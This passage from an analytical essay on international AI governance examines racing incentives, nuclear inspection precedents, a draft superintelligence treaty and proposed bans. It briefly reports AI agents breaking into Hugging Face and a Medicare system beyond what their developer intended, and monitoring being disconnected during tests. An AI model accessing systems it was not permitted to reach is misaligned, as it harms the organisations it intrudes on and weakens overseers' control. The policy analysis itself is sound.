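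### Why caution is costly

The second premise is easier to examine as a game in which two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. Each cell below shows A's result first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 30, 30 | 10, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

If B holds back, A gets 40 by racing and 30 by holding back. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and 10 by holding back. A gets 10 more by racing in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 20 each, although they would have got 30 each if both had held back. Companies can face a similar problem. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies AI agents, told Satter and colleagues that the Hugging Face attack raised the question of how much companies in a race will invest in onerous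 security. He thought they would not have oversight unless governments imposed it.

Critics can dispute the numbers. A developer whose agents break into other organisations may lose customers or face prosecution, and if those losses are large enough, racing is no longer worthwhile. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that the share of the company's computing power used to make models behave as intended had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". But he said this after the breaches had become public, so it shows at most that companies become more careful after an embarrassment. Much of the harm also falls on outsiders such as Services Australia, which gives developers less reason to prevent it. The pressure described in the second premise is real, but other incentives can sometimes outweigh it.

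Now suppose that both states sign an agreement to hold back, and a common body can impose a penalty of 40 on a cheat. Restraint is the better choice when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

If cheating gains a state 10 and the penalty is 40, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, to deter it. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a state that cheats expects 40 − 20 = 20, which is less than the 30 it gets by complying. If they catch one in ten, it expects 40 − 4 = 36, and the agreement fails. A heavier penalty could make up for poor detection, but at a 10% detection rate it would have to exceed 100, more than twice the best result in the table.

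False alarms make cheating harder to deter. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 20% of the time, that state faces an expected penalty of 8, and the chance of catching a real cheat must then exceed 45%. This matters for AI because inspectors may have to judge ambiguous records.

The result changes if A is a great power that nobody can penalise. A then races even if detection is certain, because it still gets 40 by racing. B can still be penalised. At a 50% chance of detection, B gets 10 if it obeys and expects 20 − 20 = 0 if it races, so it obeys. But B would have had 20 with no agreement, so it will not sign if it foresees this. A body that cannot restrain its strongest member may therefore have trouble keeping the others.

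### Whether states could manage without a common body

In the third premise, "alone" can mean one state acting by itself, which cannot make its rivals hold back, or states acting without an institution, in which case two states might still restrain each other.

Suppose A and B face the same choice every year, and each will respond to cheating by racing from then on. A state that cheats gains 10 in the first year, then loses 10 in every later year because it gets 20 instead of 30. Cheating is worthwhile only if the state values next year's result at less than half of this year's. The threat of retaliation deters cheating in place of the penalty, and neither side can veto the other's response. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on something similar in their 1972 arms agreements, which each side verified using its own satellites and other national means.

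Retaliation works only if each side notices cheating quickly and a one-year lead is not decisive. Some people expect the first country to build AI far beyond human ability to gain a permanent advantage. If they are right, there may be no later chance to retaliate. A common body would face the same problem, because its penalties would also come after the cheating. It would need to stop a project before completion, which requires much more power than publishing a finding that a country cheated.

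A second challenge to the premise is that the United States could have dealt with the 2026 incidents alone. OpenAI is an American company, so an American law could have required isolated testing, outside checks and prompt reports to foreign victims. Other countries can make their own systems harder to break into, which does not require restricting AI. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites.

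But an American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and a government that fears losing its lead has a reason not to pass one. Better defences are still worth having, although the potential victims have to pay for them. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Such a law could bring warnings sooner, but it would not by itself give Australian inspectors access to a laboratory in San Francisco. The third premise is true of Australia and most other countries, but only partly true of the United States, which could correct much of the problem if it chose to.

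### The record of nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's record shows that a common body can detect cheats without deterring them.

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. During the 1980s it also ran a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at a complex the inspectors were visiting. The agency discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. This failure helped bring about the stronger inspection powers of 1997. Even accurate inspection may not be enough. In early 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway and also found no evidence of a revived programme.

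Syria kept its secret for longer. It was building an undeclared reactor with North Korean help when Israel bombed the site in 2007. Questions about its nuclear activities then remained open for fifteen years, according to a British statement to the agency's board (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). The agency could not resolve them until President Bashar al-Assad fell and a new government let inspectors in. In August 2026 inspectors had to tear down walls to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a site the new government had disclosed (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). The board closed the case on 9 September (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*).

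Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declaration early, but this did not stop its weapons programme. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and its inspection agreement came into force in April 1992 (IAEA, *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*). Inspections began the following month and eventually showed that the discrepancies were significant (International Peace Institute, 2010). In 2002 North Korea disabled the agency's containment and surveillance equipment (IAEA, *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2002), and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Inspectors had been unable to visit any site in the country since April 2009, according to a 2022 agency report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

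Iran shows how much enforcement depends on the Security Council. The agency's board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions after Iran refused to halt certain nuclear activities. The next referral took much longer. Inspectors had been investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites since 2018, and the board found Iran in breach in June 2025. It then put off reporting the breach three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to three to report it. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto a penalty, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In the terms of the game, inspectors had detected the breach, but the penalty was close to zero.

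The inspectors have since lost much of their ability to detect cheating there too. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites and says safe access is impossible. In November 2026 the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

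These cases probably make the agency look worse than it is. They are famous because something went wrong, while a government that considered building a bomb but gave up for fear of inspectors would have no reason to announce it, so nobody knows how many did. Still, the four cases are little evidence that a common body can deter a determined state, especially one with a protector on the Security Council. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, can veto the Council's resolutions themselves.

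### Uranium, software and chips

Nuclear inspectors can account for the material they monitor, an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said he wanted to know where Syria's uranium was "until the last gram". A kilogram missing from a store must be somewhere else, and it can leave traces where people have handled it. But a thief can copy a model's weights onto a portable drive and leave the original in place, so an inspector who checks the original may find nothing wrong.

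The purpose of nuclear material is also easier to judge than that of an AI model. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's uranium to 3.67% enrichment, while a weapon needs about 90%. No comparable number separates a safe model from a dangerous one, since the same skills can repair software or attack it. A developer can also change how a model behaves with a little further training after an inspection.

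Chips are closer to uranium, because they are physical objects and hard to hide in large numbers. But an inspector who counts a country's chips can only work out how much computing it could do, not what it used them for. Data centres also have many ordinary uses, so finding one is much less suspicious than finding an enrichment plant.

In some ways software is easier to inspect. Testers can examine a model from another country and repeat an experiment thousands of times without using anything up. Computers can also keep detailed records of what an agent did. OpenAI used such records to find the June breach in August, after reviewing billions of runs. These records help an outside inspector only if they are complete and the company hands them over. One source told Satter and colleagues that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of OpenAI's models.

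Speed is another difficulty. The main intrusion at Hugging Face was over in three days, while Iran's case took eight years to get from the start of an investigation to the Security Council. OpenAI also said that it had not intended its agents' actions. The detection-and-penalty calculation applies to a state or company that decides to cheat, whereas the threat of a penalty can only reduce accidents by making developers take more care beforehand. Routine checks of test environments and a duty to report quickly would probably help more with accidents than a threat of sanctions.

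The fourth premise is therefore plausible for large, visible facilities in countries that other states can pressure. It is doubtful for copied model weights and weak when applied to a great power.

### What a central body would cost

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp weighed the fifth premise against the history of other international institutions. They asked how far to centralise the coordination, oversight or regulation of AI under a single global institution, and treated centralisation as a matter of degree. World trade, for example, is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements.

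One argument for a central body is that it avoids duplicated work and helps poorer countries and civil society groups, which cannot afford to send people to every meeting. It can also prevent contradictory policies. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to agree on a correction.

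A central body also has more political power. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Cihon and colleagues count this as evidence of effective central authority. It could also be seen as overreach, since the WTO affected decisions in a field it was not created to govern. A powerful AI body might similarly make national parliaments reluctant to pass their own laws.

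The first drawback of central oversight is slowness. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, about as long as OpenAI, founded in December 2015, has existed. Cihon and colleagues expected AI negotiations to be especially slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know more about AI than governments do.

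A central body may also be brittle once it exists. Lobbyists have only one institution to win over. Cihon and colleagues give the example of undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A central body may also fail to adapt as AI changes. If it becomes ineffective without collapsing, governments can point to it as a reason not to build something better. A group of smaller institutions is less likely to fail all at once, although powerful states and companies can afford to lobby each one.

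Wide membership also tends to conflict with demanding commitments. The drafters of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change weakened its legal obligations for every member so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. Governments designing an AI inspectorate would face the same choice, because strict inspections might keep the United States and China out, while rules mild enough for both to accept might miss violations.

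Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than leaving governance fragmented. They wrote before ChatGPT was released and covered all AI, from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons, so some of their concerns apply less to a body that deals only with frontier models. But a narrow remit would not make the great powers join. They also warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical, in which case a new institution would add to the dispute without settling it.

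Supporters of a strong body can reply that even a small chance of catastrophe outweighs years of tedious diplomacy. Suppose a body lowers the risk of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would do 10,000 units of harm. The body then prevents 100 units of expected harm. But the calculation must also include the harm the body itself might do. If it has a 2% chance of becoming a tool of its strongest members, and that would do 5,000 units of harm, the expected harm is also 100 units, which cancels the benefit. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, so the size of an imagined disaster cannot settle the question by itself.

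Whether central oversight is worth its risks depends heavily on how much power the body has and how easily states can undo a mistake. A service that passes on incident reports and compares test methods would be fairly cheap and could do little harm if it failed. A body that could stop any large training run might prevent much more harm, but its errors and abuses would affect everyone. Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless members renew them. These would make it easier to abandon a badly designed body, but they would also give a reluctant great power regular chances to let a well-designed one lapse.

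## What a binding treaty would require: a draft examined

A body that could stop any large training run would need a treaty behind it, and few people who propose such bodies have tried to write one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign, and call many of their numbers guesses. But the clauses show in detail what states, companies and researchers would have to give up.

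Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft mostly limits proxies for that ability that inspectors can count or watch, such as computing operations, chips and researchers' work. If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, the other parties may assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose.

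### Who would decide

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the head of a technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body. Its decisions would require consensus, so either country could block any of them. In an emergency, the head of the staff could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

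Other countries could join, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote on the rules. An amendment would bind every member as soon as the Council agreed on it, which makes this a supranational body in the strict sense. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI, and they expect a small Council to adapt faster than a large one. The sovereignty objection still applies fully to every country outside the Council. It also applies to the United States, because if a future Congress wanted looser limits, the country would need China's agreement or would have to leave the treaty.

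### Limits on training

The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU imposes extra duties. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, both above the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it. People could keep using those models, partly because nobody could recall the open ones, but further training of any model older than the agreement could not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

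A developer would need permission for any training run between 10²² FLOP and these ceilings. It would have to give the technical staff access to all its code and training data and use only methods on an approved list. One American and one Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would then both have to approve the run in writing. The staff could also pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. This is the most demanding form of the ladder's "permit" rung. However, the staff could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even for runs above the ceilings that would otherwise be banned.

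By the rule of thumb for training compute, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft would allow with approval. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same data would take nine times the permitted maximum.

### Registered chips and the limit of sixteen

Limits on operations are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft covers every group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to find all such groups, move them into declared facilities and register their location, type and serial numbers. Owners would need approval to transfer chips, and broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had watched their destruction.

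Owners could keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and admit inspectors, while a smaller owner might have to move its chips to a shared site and use them over the internet. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

New chips would go on the register as they left the factory. Most come from Taiwan, whose status makes joining a treaty led by China difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

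The number sixteen comes from a calculation. At its peak, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a fast format that stores each number in eight bits. Training never uses the whole capacity, so Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation. Sixteen chips then manage

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

At that rate, someone with an unregistered group of chips could reach 10²² FLOP, the level that requires permission, in 625,000 seconds, or just over a week. Reaching the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years, and training a model of DeepSeek-R1's size would take almost eight.

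Enforcement would be harder at smaller sites. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their proposed limit is far below 100 chips, so enforcing it would depend heavily on sales records and on owners who obey the law.

### Who would feel each limit

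| Limit | What it would mean | Who it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Frontier companies, open developers such as DeepSeek, and start-ups that train large general models |
| Further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Companies that substantially rebuild existing models, including open ones |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but below the bans | Approval from both inspectors | University groups and start-ups that train smaller models from scratch |
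| More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Registration and monitoring | Cloud companies, many university clusters and every supercomputer |
| Anything smaller | No approval, if the method is lawful | Hobbyists and most people who adapt an existing model |

The limits would apply even to fairly inexpensive training runs. If an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the same efficiency costs roughly $560,000 to $830,000, which many start-ups could afford. A run of 10²² FLOP costs about $5,600 to $8,300. A doctoral student who trained a model with 2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would use 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and would need approval from both an American and a Chinese official. These sums cover only one efficient final run, and a whole project costs more.

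Ordinary adaptation of existing models would fall below the training limits. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a further billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 4% of the level that requires permission. A company could usually adapt a chatbot to answer questions about its own products without permission.

The chip limit is broader because it depends on a machine's computing capacity, whatever its owner uses it for. A university department with three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to declare them, even if it used them only to study galaxies. Military and intelligence data centres would be covered too. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks there, and admit that other countries might find this unfair.

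### What "restricted research" covers

Limits on computing power would weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 with less than 10²⁴ FLOP after about 15 months. After five and a half years, they could do it with less than 10²² FLOP, without anyone's approval. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which may have cut the computing needed by a factor of seven by itself.

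The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computing it needs;
- methods for training a model across many places outside monitored sites;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research into distributed training is on the list because it would undermine verification. A method that removed the need for large, visible sites could make inspection useless, even if it made no model more capable. Supporters of distributed training value not needing large sites as a protection against concentrated control.

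The technical staff would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. States would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, so the treaty would conflict with free expression as well as with business. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. It could be hard to separate from restricted research, since a better way to train a model of proteins may also help to train a chatbot. The staff would have to judge such cases, and researchers would have good reason to avoid work near the boundary.

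### How inspectors would check on researchers

The draft's plan for monitoring researchers relies on there being few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if needed, asylum for themselves and their families.

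*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines this part of the plan in more detail and catalogues 28 possible mechanisms. Eight address secret projects and include intelligence gathering, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves to inspectors, and include automated reviews of their code and checks on research before publication. Five monitor the use of registered chips, and three try to stop dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. Scher notes that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One of these is a public statement by leaders that taking part in banned research is a serious offence.

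The people watched most closely would include staff at start-ups as well as giant companies. Scher's examples of organisations with the skills to break the rules include OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, a start-up known for training models on computers in different places. Academics with few resources form a separate category.

Whistleblowing looks like the most promising of these tools. It needs little new technology, and any sizeable secret project has to trust many people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The catalogue also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

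The draft's main weakness is that small experiments are hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in a small test fail at a larger scale, so a serious project would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. Scher also expects criminal penalties to cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this estimate speculative.

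Interviews would also become less useful if AI systems took over most AI research, and inspectors would need to know what the models were working on. One of the 28 mechanisms would scan users' requests and models' answers for signs of banned research. Scher prefers automated checks that pass a case to a person only when necessary. Even so, a treaty that began by counting chips could lead to screening of what people ask AI systems. He acknowledges that without proper safeguards, governments could misuse such tools for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He is also unsure how easily states could verify a research ban.

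### Sanctions, sabotage and the right to leave

A country that suspected a breach could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own laboratories. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each of them watch the other with satellites and other intelligence, as the superpowers did under their 1972 arms agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to request inspections, which the inspected state cannot refuse, but according to Scher no state has ever used it.

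The Council could respond to a breach by demanding more monitoring, taking away hardware or calling for sanctions. Here too, each of the two founding members could protect itself with a veto.

Another article would let members bypass the veto. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Force would have to be proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker would have to explain publicly what would make it stop. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

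Countries outside the agreement would also be targets. But a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that never signed it, so a strike on such a state could still be illegal under international law. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, though inspectors lost access to those sites afterwards. A threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. The draft therefore does not solve the problem of how to punish a great power safely.

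A member could withdraw with a year's notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones, and it could still face force afterwards. Scher and colleagues want to stop members from doing what North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried on with its weapons programme. But a country that must dismantle an industry before it can leave has little real freedom to withdraw.

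### The costs its drafters accept

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would forgo useful AI, America would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer losses, and secrets might be exposed to foreign inspectors. The halt could last for decades. The conditions they suggest for ending it include a field of safety research with years of proven success and broad agreement that its methods work.

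They also accept that authoritarian governments could misuse central control of computing, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would at least give societies time to prepare. They add that narrow powers, public reporting and control by several states could limit abuse.

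This reply is reasonable if superintelligence is near. If it is distant or impossible, the power it would give to a few people is imaginary, while the register of chips and the files on researchers would exist from the treaty's first year. The comparison also leaves out milder arrangements, such as compulsory outside tests, which Scher and colleagues reject for other reasons. They argue that regulators, like companies, do not know how to make superintelligence safe, and that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also expect some attacks, such as biological ones, to remain cheaper than defending against them.

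The case for the treaty depends heavily on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and they cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers to assume AI would one day outperform people at every task. Of those who answered, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The answers show that the worry is common among experts, but they are opinions about something that has never happened. Someone who put the risk at one in 10,000 could accept the whole argument for verification and still find the treaty far too burdensome.

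### A lighter ban, and the case against one

The campaign group ControlAI wants a prohibition without most of this machinery. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that an international ban "does not mean a global regulator". Strong countries would outlaw superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else built it, while letting other AI development continue. In an earlier essay in Persuasion, he suggested enforcing the ban abroad through export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, and noted that Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate the supply of advanced chips.

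ControlAI drafted a British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban AI that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the responsible human authorities. It would also restrict "precursors", resources that could help someone build such a system. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that more than 70 members of both houses supported the bill and that the government did not think it was the right approach. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

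In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a separate bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the threshold for the pause is 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

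The American ban may cover more than its title suggests. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office extends it to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and many people would call a system that only matched human performance human-level AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari again called for a pause and a ban in late November, after Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang warned that superintelligence was arriving. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may improve the bill's chances, but its sponsors must reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it.

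Miotti's version is lighter mainly because it leaves the hard clauses for later. To enforce a ban on systems that could defeat human authorities, a government has to act before one does, which means restricting precursors that soon include computing power, chips and perhaps research. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Scher and colleagues conclude from the same prospect that research must stop too, while Miotti sees it as a reason to act quickly. His coalition would avoid a central staff with power over every laboratory, but its members would have to trust one another's national inspectors or agree to some of the checks in the draft.

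Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, rejects prohibition altogether. It describes the extinction scenario as a science-fiction theme with no realistic basis in the technology, and argues that AI is more likely to protect humanity than to destroy it. A system that could help design a deadly virus might also help design a vaccine against all such viruses, so a ban meant to prevent the virus could also prevent the vaccine.

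The vaccine example is weaker against the draft treaty than against a ban on all AI, because medical research would stay legal and existing models would stay in use. It still has some force, since the best tool for such research might be a new general model above the limit. But a list of benefits doesn't show that developers could control a superintelligence. The reply supports government standards and calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. It disagrees with Miotti about whether to forbid a whole class of AI before anyone has built it.

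## When a safety rule becomes a rule about speech

The draft treaty and the proposed bans mainly concern what AI systems might do, but legislators also present some laws about what the systems say as safety measures. California's "Adam's Law", most of which takes effect in July 2027, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from encouraging minors to kill themselves or use drugs. It also restricts "excessive praise or flattery", according to *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, by the American free-speech group FIRE. FIRE objects that developers cannot tell how much praise is excessive. Both duties are meant to protect children, but the restriction on praise extends to the ordinary tone of a conversation.

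An international safety body could widen its reach in the same way, so its founders would need to know which kinds of rule they were allowing it to make.

### Four kinds of rule

- A capability rule covers what a model is able to do. For example, a developer may not release a model that can carry out a cyberattack unaided.
- An action rule covers what an AI agent does outside the conversation. For example, an agent may not delete a company's files without permission.
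- A content rule covers what a model may say or show on a subject. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent is one.
- A viewpoint rule is a content rule that allows one opinion on a subject and forbids another. A law that let chatbots praise a war but not criticise it would be one.

Testers can check a capability before anyone uses the model, and an agent's logs can show what it did. To enforce a content rule, someone has to interpret words or pictures. Under a viewpoint rule, that person also has to decide which opinions are acceptable.

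| Case | A rule that would cover it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a server | Agents may not access a computer without its owner's consent | Action |
| A chatbot gives instructions for making a pathogen | Developers may not release a model that gives a novice substantial help | Capability, but close to content |
| A chatbot gives a false polling date | Chatbots may not misstate when, where or how to vote | Content |
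| A chatbot writes satire about a head of state | Chatbots may not insult the head of state | Viewpoint |
| A chatbot describes a disputed massacre | Chatbots may not contradict the official account | Viewpoint |

An AI agent that breaks into a server does so by writing commands, which are text, but the harm does not depend on anyone reading or believing them. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* likewise distinguishes a chatbot that supplies information from an agent that acts in the world. This distinction fails when the action is publishing. An agent that posts a thousand comments about an election is using somebody's website and also contributing to a debate, so a ban on unapproved posting would restrict speech.

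Capability and content are hard to separate in the pathogen case, because the dangerous ability is giving good instructions, and testers measure it by asking for them. But under a capability rule, testers would compare how far a novice gets with the model and without it, so a model that only explains how smallpox spread would pass. A filter on the whole subject would also block that explanation, and probably some of the questions that vaccine researchers need to ask.

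Minnesota's ban on "nudification" has a similar problem. The law forbids AI technology that turns a real person's picture into a sexual image, with penalties of up to $500,000. It is written as a limit on what a product can do, but Elon Musk's company xAI calls it a "content-based ban" on speech, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. In September 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Neither reason settles whether the law is constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

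A neutrally worded rule can have a one-sided effect on speech. A ban on insulting the president is a viewpoint rule, because praise stays legal. A ban on all fabricated images of politicians applies to both flattery and mockery, but satirists rely on fabrication much more than admirers do. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators* describes a German editor who received a seven-month suspended sentence for sharing a fake picture of the interior minister holding a sign that read "I hate freedom of speech". The article also reports a survey of 33 countries in which at most 38% of respondents in any country approved of political deepfakes. Bans on them may therefore be popular, which makes it more important to check what else they cover.

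An election authority sets the polling date, so its announcement settles which date is correct. No authority can settle by announcement how many people soldiers killed in the massacre, and the government that publishes the official figure may have ordered the shooting. A duty to be "accurate" would therefore be a fairly safe content rule for polling dates but could easily become a viewpoint rule for massacres. A ban on the whole subject can have the same effect. FIRE notes that China requires AI tools such as DeepSeek to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid topics such as Tiananmen. Banning a topic formally treats every opinion about it alike, but it protects the people who least want the topic discussed.

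### The test in Article 19

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 parties, offers a way to judge rules on content. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions, which states may never restrict, and the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. States may restrict the second only if they pass a three-stage test:

1. **Law.** A law must set out the restriction, precisely enough for people to know what it forbids.
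2. **Aim.** The restriction must serve one of the listed aims: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The state must show that the restriction is needed for that aim, that nothing milder would work, and that the damage to expression is not excessive.

Garay and González Mama (2025), in *CELE submission to the Committee of Ministers' public consultation*, apply this test to AI. They work at a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires and were commenting on draft Council of Europe guidance. They argue that a state must pass the test whether it restricts AI-generated content directly or indirectly, and that vague definitions fail the first stage. They also point out that Article 19 protects mistaken and controversial ideas. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 made a similar case to the UN's AI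 Advisory Body about limits on algorithms that restrict expression online.

The Covenant binds states, so a company that decides on its own to make its chatbot avoid politics does not violate it. An international body's recommendation is not a law. But a government that used the recommendation to press companies into removing lawful content would be restricting speech indirectly, and that restriction would have to pass the test.

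Suppose a state bans chatbot providers from misstating when, where or how to vote in an official election. The rule passes the first stage because providers can look up the correct answer in advance. It passes the second because it protects other people's right to vote.

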